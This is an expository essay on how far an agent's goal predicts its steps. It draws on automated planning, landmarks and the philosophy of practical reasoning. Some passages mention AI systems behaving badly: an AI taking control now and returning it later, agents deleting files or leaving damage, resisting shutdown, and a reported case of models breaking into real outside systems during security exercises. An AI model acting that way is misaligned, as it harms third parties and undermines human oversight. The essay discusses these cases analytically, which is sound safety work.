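# Predicting the steps of a goal-directed agent: what the goal fixes and what must be added

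## Goals, plans and the steps between

An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, and its goal is what it tries to bring about. A commuter driving to work, a chess program and a frog swimming up for air are all agents in this sense. People use goals to predict behaviour all the time. Someone who knows that a colleague has to be in Lyon by noon will expect to find that colleague at the station at nine. This prediction also depends on the railway timetable and on the assumption that the colleague would rather spend two hours on a train than a night on a coach. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each encountered the question of how much of such a prediction comes from the goal and how much from everything else.

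The most exact vocabulary for goals, plans and the steps between them comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out sequences of actions. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) date the field to about 1966 and trace it to the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy.

### States, actions, plans and policies

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses to record. An *action* turns one state into another, and most actions are available only in some states. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person at home. They describe each state by whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The person starts inside, without the keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to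 be outside with the keys. Two states fit the goal, since the door may end up locked or unlocked.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. For the person at home, "get the keys, open the door, leave" is a plan, but "open the door, leave" is not, because nobody in this model can open the door without the keys.

Plans of this sort suit a world in which the agent knows the whole starting state, each action has exactly one result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Where an action can have several results, a fixed sequence may fail as soon as one is unexpected. The agent then needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it may find itself in. The psychologist William James described this flexibility in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. With the lover, he wrote,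 it is "the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". Filings separated from a magnet by a card will press against the card forever, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, will climb it or find a way round.

### Outcome goals and history goals

An *outcome goal* is a set of acceptable final states. The agent meets the goal if it finishes in one of them. "Be outside with the keys" and "be in Lyon" are both outcome goals.

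A *history goal* depends on both the final state and how it came about. For example, if the goal is "arrive without using the toll road", two drivers can be in the same car park at the same time when only one of them has met it, because the other took the toll road.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) builds both ideas into a planning program as restrictions on what a software agent may do to a user's files. Under "dont-disturb", a condition that holds at the start must still hold after every action. Under "restore", it must hold only after the last action, unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, an agent searching old mail in compressed files may unpack them under "restore" if it packs them again afterwards, but under "dont-disturb" it may not unpack them at all.

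In the essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that *there will be lots of paperclips* is a condition on the future state of the world, while *humans will remain in control* is a condition on everything that happens between now and then. If we weaken the second condition to *humans will ultimately wind up in control*, an AI system could satisfy it by taking control away now and handing it back much later.

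Whether a goal is an outcome goal or a history goal depends on what the state records. If the state records only the driver's position, avoiding the toll road is a history goal. If it also records whether the driver has used the toll road, the same wish becomes an outcome goal, which is to be at the destination with that entry at "no". *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) turns this into a general method. History goals are written in a logic for describing the states so far, with operators such as "once" (at some point up to now) and "historically" (at every point up to now). The planning program then tracks a truth value for each relevant part of the goal. It does not need a full record of the past, because "never on the toll road so far" is true now exactly when it was true one step ago and the present step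 is off the toll road. The result is an ordinary final-state problem only slightly larger than the original.

The same device connects two definitions of a policy. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, and De Giacomo and colleagues let a policy choose based on the entire history. A policy that looks only at the present state can make the same choices, provided the state records everything about the past that matters.

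### The claim

The claim examined here is that a goal that names only a final outcome constrains only that outcome's properties. Let F be the set of final states that satisfy the agent. A sequence of actions meets the goal if its last state belongs to F. Two sequences that end in the same state therefore both meet the goal or both miss it, even if their earlier steps differ.

The goal alone excludes no steps. Any sequence of actions could meet the goal in a world where the first action brings about the outcome and the rest leave it in place. Someone who knows the goal, but not the starting state or what the actions do, cannot rule out that world and so cannot rule out the sequence. Someone who also knows the situation can rule out sequences, and may even find that every plan passes through the same point, but that conclusion follows from the goal and the situation together.

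The phrase "properties of that outcome" covers only the properties that the goal mentions. The person who wants to be outside with the keys may leave the door open or locked, so the goal leaves part of the final state unspecified, as well as the whole path.

An outcome goal can also restrict the path indirectly, through traces that the path leaves behind. For example, the outcome goal "Be in Lyon with fifty euros left" may well exclude the motorway, but only given the price of the toll, which is a fact about the situation.

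In this form, the claim follows almost directly from the definition of an outcome goal, and few people would dispute it. It is still worth stating because people who predict an agent's steps from its goal often don't state their other premises.

### A map with one bridge

A small road map makes it possible to check such premises one at a time. A driver starts at S and wants to be at G. A river separates S, A and C from D, E and G, and B is the only bridge. All roads are two-way, with these driving times:

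| Road | S–A | S–C | A–B | C–B | B–D | B–E | D–G | E–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The state is the driver's position, with no record of the route. An action is a drive along one road to its other end. The goal is an outcome goal with a single acceptable final state, G. Four routes get there without visiting any place twice:

| Route | Minutes |
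|---|---|
| S–A–B–D–G | 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8 |
| S–A–B–E–G | 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8 |
| S–C–B–D–G | 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 |
| S–C–B–E–G | 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 |

Other plans also achieve the goal. A driver who reaches A, goes back to S for a forgotten wallet and sets out again by the quickest way still reaches G, after 12 minutes. Since a driver can repeat a loop any number of times, the goal has infinitely many plans.

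The standard definition of a plan allows such loops, so researchers who want to exclude them have to add a rule. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), for example, admits only sequences in which no state occurs twice and a goal state occurs only at the end, because cycles are redundant. This rule is sensible for a program that searches for plans, but using it to predict what a driver will do adds an assumption that can fail, as the example of the forgotten wallet shows.

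A policy for the same map has to cover more places than any one route. It might send the driver from S to A, from A to B, from B to D and from D to G, but it also needs instructions for C and E, in case a closed road or a wrong turning puts the driver there.

### What else a prediction draws on

An observer who knows the driver's goal can write down the last entry of the route. The other entries require more information, starting with the driver's situation. The roads may leave only one way through at some point, as the single bridge does here. Being on the bridge is a *landmark*, the planning term for a fact that is true at some point in every successful plan.

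The agent's steps also depend on what it wants to minimize. The table gives minutes, but a driver may care more about fuel or tolls, and someone driving for pleasure may not care about time at all.

Predicting the agent's steps also requires an assumption about how it chooses among plans. The usual one is the *least-cost rule*, by which the agent takes a plan with the lowest total cost. Real drivers also follow habit, or the car in front. A driver who hates wasting time may still take the slow road because she always has, so an observer who knows her costs can predict the wrong route.

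It is easy to bring in these extra premises without noticing. In the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggests that the distinguishing feature of a goal-directed agent is that an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves the goal. This is a fair account of how people reason, but the goal alone may not determine which behaviour is best. Judged only by the outcome "be at G", the 8-minute route and the 12-minute route with the forgotten wallet achieve the goal equally well. To call either route better, an observer needs a further measure, such as travel time. To expect the driver to take the better route, the observer also needs a rule for how the driver chooses.

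### Why AI safety researchers look at the steps

People who give instructions to a machine tend to state the result they want and leave the rest to common sense. Weld and Etzioni imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagined a program that brings disk use below 90 per cent by deleting irreplaceable files. Three decades later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns similarly of an assistant that deletes things when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". In all these cases the damage is visible in the final outcome, in properties that nobody mentioned.

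The steps themselves can also be harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine. Their instructions falsely described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and did not state which systems were in scope. Anthropic found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercise, and called their willingness to take harmful actions to complete the task "recklessness".

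Arguments about more capable systems also depend on predicting steps. For example, the worry that an AI agent would stop people from switching it off is a prediction about what the agent would do in a new situation, as *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* notes.

### What reasoning, experiment and observation can show

Reasoning can establish what holds for every plan on a given map, or for every agent that obeys a given rule. For example, anyone can check the list of four routes by following each branch to its end. But reasoning from the map cannot establish whether a particular driver judges routes by how many minutes they take, or whether the map is accurate.

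An experimenter can change the situation and see whether the steps change while the outcome stays the same. James describes a frog and some air bubbles at the bottom of a vessel of water. Both rise straight to the surface, so watching them rise doesn't show which would find another way if its path were blocked. If a jar full of water is inverted over them, the bubbles lodge under its bottom, while the frog explores, swims down again and comes out round the rim. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example of two programs that play noughts and crosses. One calculates the best move from the rules, the other looks up its moves in a giant table, and they play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any competent opponent.

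Tests like these show whether behaviour follows the outcome when conditions change, but less about what inside the agent is responsible. James reports the physiologist Goltz's finding that frogs without cerebral hemispheres often escaped from under the jar too.

Records of agents going about their own business show the drawbacks people really face and how often they take each route, which a laboratory mostly cannot show. But these records are hard to interpret because, as Levine puts it, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A history goal can also be made elaborate enough to fit any behaviour. Suppose an observer sees a driver go from S to G by way of C in nine minutes. The driver may dislike the road through A, may wrongly believe that it is shut, or may have made the trip in order to pass through C.

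## Why wanting an end does not yet imply a particular action

On the map with one bridge, the driver's goal leaves four sensible routes open. Philosophers have studied this gap between goal and action more generally, as a question about *practical reasoning*, the reasoning by which people get from what they want to what they do.

### The cloak and the house

Philosophers still use two examples from Chapter 7 of Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium*, written in the fourth century BC. One man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he sets about making a cloak. If the cloak requires B and B requires A, he begins with A. Another man thinks that he ought to make something good and that a house is something good, so he immediately makes a house.

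*On the So-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2022) finds two patterns in these examples. The cloak-maker reasons to a *necessary means*, a step without which the end cannot come about. He thinks, "I will make a cloak; I cannot make one without doing A; so I will do A." The house-builder reasons to a *sufficient means*, a step that would bring the end about even if other steps would too. Aristotle's cloak example contains both patterns. A blanket is also a covering, so the step from needing a covering to making a cloak is to a sufficient means, like the step to the house. Only the steps back from the cloak to B and A are to necessary means.

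An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "I will reach G; I will reach G only if I do A; so I will do A" is valid. "I will reach G; if I do X, I will reach G; so I will do X" is not, because the premises can both be true of someone who reaches G by doing Y instead. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. If we add the premise that X and Y are the only ways to reach G, then "I will do X or Y" follows, but neither "I will do X" nor "I will do Y" does.

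These arguments begin with "I will", but an observer usually knows only that somebody *wants* something. A woman may want to make a cloak that requires wool, yet buy none because she thinks linen will do, or because she sees the price and gives up. Even a necessary means therefore supports only a conditional prediction, in this case that if she makes the cloak, she will have got wool.

In *Book 3* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that when an end can be reached by several means, people consider which is easiest and best. Aune argues in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning* that this comparison still does not make the choice deducible. "I will do X" does not follow from "I will reach G" and "X is the easiest way to reach G" without the further premise that I prefer easy ways. Aune considers such a premise artificial, because people do not normally deduce their choices from anything.

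Aristotle may never have meant to deduce a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), his examples illustrate how an animal moves because it has a desire and perceives something within reach that would satisfy it. A thirsty animal that sees water drinks it, even if there is another pool behind its back. On this reading, the house example describes a cause, so it doesn't have to be a valid argument. But an observer could then predict that the builder will make a house only by knowing that a house, and not a ship, came to the builder's mind.

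### Kenny's logic of satisfactory plans

People reason to sufficient means all the time, and it would be odd to call them all illogical. The philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed in "Practical Inference" (1966) that they follow a different logic. Ordinary logic preserves truth, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, while Kenny's logic preserves *satisfactoriness*. A plan is satisfactory relative to a set of wishes if carrying it out would fulfil every wish in the set. An inference from one plan to another is valid if the new plan is satisfactory for every set of wishes for which the old one was.

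This definition reverses the direction of ordinary logic. If carrying out plan P guarantees everything in a set of wishes W, and carrying out plan Q guarantees P, then Q also guarantees W. We may therefore pass from P to Q whenever Q implies P, whereas ordinary logic requires that P imply Q. For example, given the timetable, catching the nine o'clock train implies being in Lyon by noon. For the colleague who has to be there by then, Kenny's logic therefore allows the step from being in Lyon by noon to catching that train.

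The house-builder's reasoning is then valid, and Kenny can explain why someone who finds a good enough means and acts on it has made no error. But too many other conclusions are also valid. If a coach also reaches Lyon before noon, the colleague can just as validly conclude "I'll take the coach". Whenever an end has rival means, Kenny's logic allows valid arguments from the same true premises to reach conclusions that exclude each other, which ordinary logic never does.

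Plans with pointless additions are satisfactory too. Taking the train and insulting the conductor still gets the colleague to Lyon by noon. Kenny accepted that further wishes can defeat a practical conclusion, whereas a valid deduction in ordinary logic stays valid whatever premises we add. Once we add the wish to be polite, the plan with the insult no longer fulfils every wish. Ruling out the bad plans therefore requires listing everything the colleague cares about, and even with a complete list, both the train and the coach may remain satisfactory.

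Philosophers still disagree about whether practical reasoning needs its own logic. *The Inference to the Best Means* (1976) counts Kenny and G. E. M. Anscombe among those who allow practical inferences with no counterpart in reasoning about facts, while Aune thinks ordinary logic is enough. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (2022) argues that practical inference has a distinctive form, but reports that Anscombe later came to think the question of form hardly mattered. This disagreement matters little for prediction, because all of them describe which decisions are reasonable, and people do not always make the reasonable decision.

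### Explaining an action by its reasons

This difference between what is reasonable and what people do was central to a dispute about historical explanation in the 1950s and 1960s. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that we explain an event by deriving it from particular facts and general laws, or at least by showing that they made it probable. One of his examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles swelled out from under upturned hot tumblers and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, and the air cooled again as the glass did. These facts, together with the gas laws, lead us to expect the bubbles to swell and then shrink.

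The Canadian philosopher William Dray objected that historians explain people's actions differently. They reconstruct the agent's reasons in order to show that the action was the thing to have done in the circumstances as the agent saw them. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets the two models side by side, much as follows:

| Premise | Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | A was in a situation of type C | A was in a situation of type C |
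| The agent | (none) | A was a rational agent |
| The link to action | In a situation of type C, the thing to do is X | In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X |
| Conclusion | A did X | A did X |

As Hempel reads Dray, C includes the agent's end, the agent's beliefs about the circumstances and the available means, and any moral or religious norms the agent accepts. The goal is therefore already among the premises of both models.

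Hempel objects that Dray's link, "X was the thing to do", gives us grounds to believe that doing X would have been rational, but not that A did it. A man with toothache, a free afternoon and a good dentist nearby has strong reason to go, but may still stay at home. Hempel therefore replaces the norm with a generalization about how rational agents behave, and adds the premise that A was a rational agent at the time. By "rational agent" he means a person who tends to act in certain ways, given certain aims and beliefs. We have to find out whether somebody has these tendencies, just as we have to find out whether a piece of metal is magnetic.

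A defender of Dray can answer that historians already know what happened and want to see the point of it. As the philosopher Patten summarizes Dray's position, understanding a rational agent's action means seeing that it was appropriate in the agent's situation. That may be enough after the event, but someone making a prediction does not yet know what the agent will do, and so needs Hempel's extra premise or a substitute for it.

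That premise is difficult to defend, though. *Explaining the Explainers* raises the case of Thomas Becket, who changed his whole way of life when he became an archbishop. People can revise or reject the rules they have lived by, so it is hard to find a true generalization about rational agents that covers what Becket did. *Dray on Rational Explanation* quotes an earlier version of Hempel's model in which a rational agent will "probably" do X. This weaker premise is easier to believe, but it makes the conclusion only probable too.

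### When several actions are equally rational

Even if we grant the premise, it may not imply a particular action. Let C be the situation of a driver at S who wants to reach G as soon as possible and knows all the driving times. It is false that any rational agent in C will take S–A–B–D–G, because a rational driver could just as well go by E. The true generalization is that any rational agent in C will take one of the two 8-minute routes, and this doesn't imply whether the driver will go by D or E.

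Hempel argued that an end and a body of evidence do not always determine one best action. Several actions may rank equally by the same criterion of rationality, and for some decisions there is no agreed criterion. He therefore rejected Gibson's claim that it is an elementary logical point that, on given evidence, there is only one correct answer to the question of how best to achieve an end. Hempel held that this is not a point of logic and is also false.

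To illustrate the lack of an agreed criterion, he imagines that someone offers you a metal ball as a present. You may draw it from either of two urns, but you don't know the proportions of the metals in them. You value a platinum ball at 1000, a gold one at 100, a silver one at 10 and a lead one at 1.

| Urn | Contents | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Platinum and lead | 1 | 1000 |
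| Second | Gold and silver | 10 | 100 |

A cautious person who follows the *maximin* rule compares the worst results and draws from the second urn, while an optimist who follows the *maximax* rule compares the best results and draws from the first. They have the same information and want the same things to the same degree, so to predict which urn each will choose, we also need to know how they deal with uncertainty.

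Hempel's main historical example has the same kind of gap. In 1870 the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck wanted a war with France. King William sent him a calm telegram from Ems, reporting that he had refused a French demand, and let Bismarck decide whether to publish the contents. Bismarck cut the text so that the king seemed to have insulted the French envoy, then published it, and France mobilized.

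Bismarck gives his reasons in his memoirs. He could publish the edited text, publish the original or publish nothing, and he thought only the edited text was likely to bring about the war. His goal and beliefs explain his choice. But as Hempel points out, they do not explain why the idea of editing the telegram occurred to him. Bismarck must also have considered different ways of cutting the text, but neither he nor the historians list them. A French diplomat who knew that Bismarck wanted war might have expected a provocation, but could hardly have predicted this telegram, let alone its wording.

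### An almost empty principle

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the assumption of rationality a much smaller role. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), he begins with a model that shows why lunar eclipses recur, in which a small wooden earth circles a lamp that stands for the sun, and a small moon circles the earth. To represent how the parts act on each other, we need Newton's laws, which in Popper's word "animate" the model. Social scientists also build models of typical situations, and Popper counts the agents' aims and relevant knowledge as part of the situation, especially their knowledge of how to achieve those aims. To animate such a model, he thinks we need only the *rationality principle*, the assumption that the agents act appropriately to the situation.

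In *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, Miller (2012) discusses an example from a longer version of Popper's paper, in which a man named Richard crosses a road. The model includes the cars, the traffic signs, the rules of the road, Richard's aim of crossing safely and what he knows about all this, but not any Sanskrit texts he may know. The rationality principle adds only that Richard does what suits the situation.

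Popper calls the principle almost empty because everything about what agents want, know or are able to do is in the model. He also calls it false. Under the principle, agents always act appropriately, and one flustered driver desperately trying to park where there is no space is enough to refute that. He still regards it as a good approximation to the truth. The principle does not mention efficiency, unlike the "principle of rational action" in later research on infants, so the 9-minute routes across the bridge may also count as appropriate.

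When a prediction fails, Popper would blame the model before the principle, and he gives four reasons. We already know that the principle is not strictly true, so we learn more by finding a mistake in the model than by showing this again. Since the principle is close to the truth, a drastic failure is probably due mainly to the model. People who give up the principle can explain anything by assuming a different sort of inappropriate behaviour each time. And most rival theories share the principle, so a test that decides between them does not test it.

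If the driver unexpectedly goes by C, an observer who follows Popper's advice will look for the reason in the roads, her beliefs or her aims. Such a reason would help predict tomorrow's trip, while calling her irrational would not. But an observer can make any route look appropriate in this way, so the advice is useful only if the observer has evidence about the road or the driver besides the route itself.

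Critics have accused Popper of contradicting himself. He held that scientists should try to refute their theories and give up the ones that fail, yet here he protects a principle that he calls false. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, reports a sharper charge from the philosopher Robert Nadeau. When Popper calls the principle false, he is referring to the situation agents are actually in. But when he discusses incompetent generals and neurotic patients, he defends the principle by saying that they act appropriately to the situation *as they see it*. Nadeau regards this as a new principle, and an empty one, because any action is appropriate to some view of the situation.

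Lagueux replies that Popper makes two separate decisions. He classifies the principle as an empirical statement that is strictly false, and he chooses to revise the model rather than the principle when a theory fails a test. Scientists need a policy about what to revise because a failed test does not show which part of the theory is at fault. This seems a good answer to the charge of contradiction, since we can consistently believe that a statement is false and that we would usually learn more by changing something else.

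Lagueux also denies that the principle becomes empty when it concerns the situation as the agent sees it. Popper mentions a man who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist. The man acts appropriately to what he can see. The flustered driver sees that the space is too small but tries to park anyway, so his behaviour does not fit even his own view of the situation. Lagueux admits that the line between these cases is hard to draw. The driver may need to let off steam, in which case his hopeless manoeuvres do serve an aim. Lagueux also concedes that if we have described the driver's situation correctly, it makes no sense to blame the description.

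Lagueux reads "close to the truth" as meaning true in most cases. Miller disagrees and treats the principle as an idealization, like the assumption in the physics of gases that molecules do not attract one another. It describes how people would act if nothing limited or distracted their thinking, and it can be useful even if distraction is common. But Miller does not think Popper's reasons justify keeping the principle in every case, because people sometimes depart from it systematically.

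Miller's evidence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first of two choices he adapts from theirs, you receive $200 and can either take another $100 for certain or accept an even chance of another $200. In the second, you receive $400 and must either return $100 or accept an even chance of returning $200. In both, the safe option leaves you with $300, and the gamble leaves you with an even chance of $200 or $400. Yet Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose.

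If these people care only about how much money they end up with, no correction to the sums or the probabilities will explain why they choose differently. We could save the principle by adding a dislike of losses to their aims, but this turns an outcome goal into a history goal, because it now matters whether they arrived at $300 from above or from below.

### Rationality as a method and as a presupposition

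The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the assumption of rationality into an explicit method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*. As he describes it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), you treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. Someone playing against a chess computer usually cannot calculate what the circuits will do and may not know the program, but can still look for the computer's best reply and expect that move. Dennett justifies the method by its success. Where it fails, we can predict from what we know about how the thing works.

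Hempel wanted an extra premise for the step from "ought to do" to "will do." The method also doesn't determine which of two equally good actions, such as two chess moves, an agent will choose. Dennett admits that it is almost useless for predicting the exact shares a trader will buy or the exact words a politician will use in a speech. However, he sees an advantage in this lack of detail, because it lets us follow events several steps ahead. He imagines a US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. This would be unheard of, but we could still predict dozens of its consequences.

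For Hempel, "A was a rational agent" is a further claim about A, which we could discover to be false. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in essays including "Mental Events" (1970) and "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976) that we already assume a good deal of rationality when we attribute beliefs and desires to A. We find out what people believe and want by looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of what they say and do, so we don't check whether they are rational as a separate, later step.

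In Hempel's example, Henry's belief that the streets are slushy leads us to expect him to put on galoshes only if he also wants to go out and keep his feet dry, and is not in too much of a hurry. If he leaves in his slippers, we will probably change our minds about one of these. Davidson claims that if no reasonably coherent set of beliefs and desires fitted a creature's behaviour, we would have no grounds for saying it had any.

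Hempel saw that this might make his premise impossible to refute, since nothing would count as irrational if we always responded to odd behaviour by revising the person's goals or beliefs. (Later work on inferring goals proved a related result, that we cannot separate an agent's goal from its way of planning by observing its behaviour alone.) Hempel answered that we sometimes have good reason to keep the goals and beliefs we attributed to the person and drop the assumption that she acted rationally. She may overlook something she knows, forget part of what she is trying to achieve or make a mistake in working out what to do, especially when she is tired or short of time.

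Davidson did not deny any of this. His "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) discusses people who judge that one action would be better and then do another. But he thought that no one could be completely irrational. So when we say that the driver wants to get to G quickly, we already assume that her behaviour mostly makes sense given her beliefs and desires. To predict her route this evening, we also have to assume that she is not too tired to notice the turning for A.

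## Steps that every successful plan must contain

A driver who is too tired to notice the turning for A may go by C instead, but if she reaches G, she will have crossed the bridge at B. We can conclude this from her goal and the road map, without assuming she is rational, in a hurry or paying attention.

### Landmarks

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) gives an exact definition of a step that every successful plan must contain. A planning task consists of a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A fact L is a *landmark* of the task if, for every plan a₁, …, aₙ that reaches the goal, L is true after the first i actions for some i from 0 to n.

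Since i can be 0 or n, facts that hold at the start and facts in the goal are trivially landmarks. On the map these are "at S" and "at G". "At B" is a more informative landmark. A driver who doesn't cross B can only move between S, A and C, so the 8-minute routes, the 12-minute trip with the forgotten wallet and all the longer loops pass through B. "At A" is not a landmark, because S–C–B–D–G avoids it.

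A *disjunctive landmark* is a set of facts, at least one of which must be true at some point in every plan. The map has two useful ones, "at A or at C" and "at D or at E". Adding facts to the set makes the landmark less informative. "At A, B, C, D or E" is also a landmark, but it only rules out going directly from S to G.

The definition covers only successful plans. A driver who gives up at A never gets to B, so to predict that she will be at B, we also have to assume that she will succeed. If the goal is impossible, every fact counts as a landmark, because there is no successful plan in which the fact never holds.

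### The order of landmarks

Landmarks often have to come in a certain order. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves one block at a time. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and D stands on C. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. The arm can put C on A only if it is holding C, and it can pick C up only if nothing is on top of it. This gives a chain of landmarks:

clear(C) → holding(C) → on(C, A)

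Each arrow is a *necessary order*, meaning that the first fact must be true immediately before any action that makes the second true. A *greedy necessary order* requires this only the first time the second fact becomes true. On the road map, the driver must come from A or C when she first reaches B, but she can return to B from D. She always enters G from D or E. Every successful trip therefore includes A or C, then B, then D or E, then G.

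Hoffmann and colleagues also define *reasonable orders*, which a plan may break. Suppose the arm immediately puts B on D. This achieves half of the goal, but D is still on C, so the arm will have to take B off again to get at C. It is reasonable to clear C first. An observer can predict from the goal and the situation alone that the arm will clear C at some point, but to predict that it will do so before placing B, the observer must also assume that it avoids wasted work.

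### How programs find landmarks

To find out whether a fact is a landmark without checking infinitely many plans, we remove every action that makes it true and ask whether the goal is still achievable. If we close all the roads into B, the driver can't reach G, so being at B is a landmark. Being at A isn't one, because she can still go by C when all the roads into A are closed. The test is exact for any fact that is neither true at the start nor part of the goal.

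It can also be very slow. A description with n yes-or-no facts allows up to 2ⁿ states, so the three facts about the person at home gave eight, while thirty facts could give more than a billion. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, but no one has found one.

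The proof shows that recognising landmarks is as hard as deciding whether a planning task has any solution, which is also PSPACE-complete. It adds to any planning task a bypass from the start to the goal, with a single stop at L. L is then a landmark exactly when the original task has no solution, because only then must every plan use the bypass. A method that always recognised landmarks could therefore always tell whether a task has a solution. Conversely, the removal test turns a question about a landmark into a question about whether a plan exists.

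In practice, programs find only some of the landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues' program works backwards from the goal. It finds any condition shared by the actions that could achieve a goal fact, such as holding C before putting it on A. That condition becomes a candidate landmark, and the program repeats the process from there. If the actions share no condition, it can look one step further back. For example, the last drive to G may start from D or E, but a driver first reaches either of them from B.

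To save time, the program considers only the earliest ways of making each fact true, which can lead to errors. In one example, a traveller can get from one city to another by a short road through one town or a longer road through two. The program first lists the town on the short road as a candidate, then drops it when the removal test shows that the long road still works. An observer who has only seen people take the short road could easily assume that the town is necessary and never correct the mistake.

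The program also speeds up the test by running it in a simplified world where no action undoes anything. For example, a driver who leaves S for A counts as being in both places. The program can easily calculate what is achievable in this world. If the goal can't be reached even here after removing the actions that make a fact true, that fact must be a landmark of the real task. But the simplified world can contain shortcuts that the real one lacks, so the program misses some landmarks.

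### More actions, fewer landmarks

Giving an agent more actions can remove landmarks but never add them, provided the start, the goal and the effects and requirements of the old actions stay the same. Let P be the set of plans that reach the goal using only the old actions, and P′ the set of plans that reach it when the new actions are also available. Every plan in P is also in P′, because the agent can ignore the new actions. If L is a landmark after the change, it is true at some point in every plan in P′, and therefore in every plan in P, so it was already a landmark before the change.

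The converse is false. Suppose a ferry starts running from S to D. All the old routes still work, but S–D–G is now a plan too, and it avoids A, B and C, so "at B" and "at A or at C" are no longer landmarks. "At D or at E" is still a landmark, because the only roads into G come from those two places. We can still predict that the driver will pass through B or D, but this is weaker than predicting that the driver will pass through B. The ferry has this effect on the landmarks however slow or expensive it is, although its speed and price do affect whether it changes the cheapest route.

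Removing actions can create landmarks. If the road from C to B closes, every plan passes through A, so "at A" becomes a landmark.

Hoffmann and colleagues saw this effect when they tested their program on missions in which rovers collect samples on another planet. If only one rover can reach and analyse a sample, its presence at the sample's location is a landmark. With several rovers, there were usually several ways to do each job, and the program found only trivial landmarks. They therefore ran their experiments with a single rover.

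The claim that an agent will have to do X is about every successful plan, so it depends on knowing every action open to the agent, and one overlooked action can make it false. Crediting the agent with too many actions is safer than crediting it with too few, because an observer who assumes too many may miss some real landmarks but will not name any false ones. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, use a similar argument for problems where actions have uncertain results. They look for landmarks in a version of the problem where the planner can choose the result of each action, and prove that any landmark found there is also a landmark of the original problem.

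It is hard to be sure that a list of actions is complete. An observer of the river crossing may forget that the driver has a friend with a boat. Anyone who believed the false instructions in the security exercises that Anthropic assessed would have concluded that every successful plan had to stay inside a simulation. The problem is worse when the agent is more capable than the observer, because the agent may find actions the observer has never thought of.

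### Necessary steps and usual steps

In everyday speech, "has to" often describes an action that is merely usual or convenient. For example, we might say that the colleague has to take the nine o'clock train to Lyon, even though there is also a coach.

Facts and actions that appear in most plans but not all are still worth knowing about. Kim and Sridharan (2024), in *Relevance Score*, devised a score that identifies them and used it to guide a planning program's search. Compared with a landmark-based method, the score did much better on problems that had only trivial landmarks but worse on problems with well-defined ones.

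However, a step that appears in most plans may not be one that most agents take. A is on only two of the four direct routes from S to G, but if all drivers take 8-minute routes, they will all go through A.

A step that has always happened so far may still be unnecessary. Pérez-Corral, Garrido and Sebastia (2025), in *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation*, had a program learn the order of landmarks from many tasks of the same kind. In their block-stacking tasks, a block was always clear before the arm held it, and this ordering is necessary. The ordering "on the table, then held" appeared in only 29 per cent of cases, since the arm can also lift a block off another block. They warn that an ordering that holds in every task in the data could fail in others.

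### Recognising a goal from its landmarks

Landmarks can also help an observer infer an agent's goal from its steps. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019), Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi start from a list of candidate goals and find the landmarks of each one. They then calculate what share of each goal's landmarks the agent has achieved, and choose the goal with the highest share.

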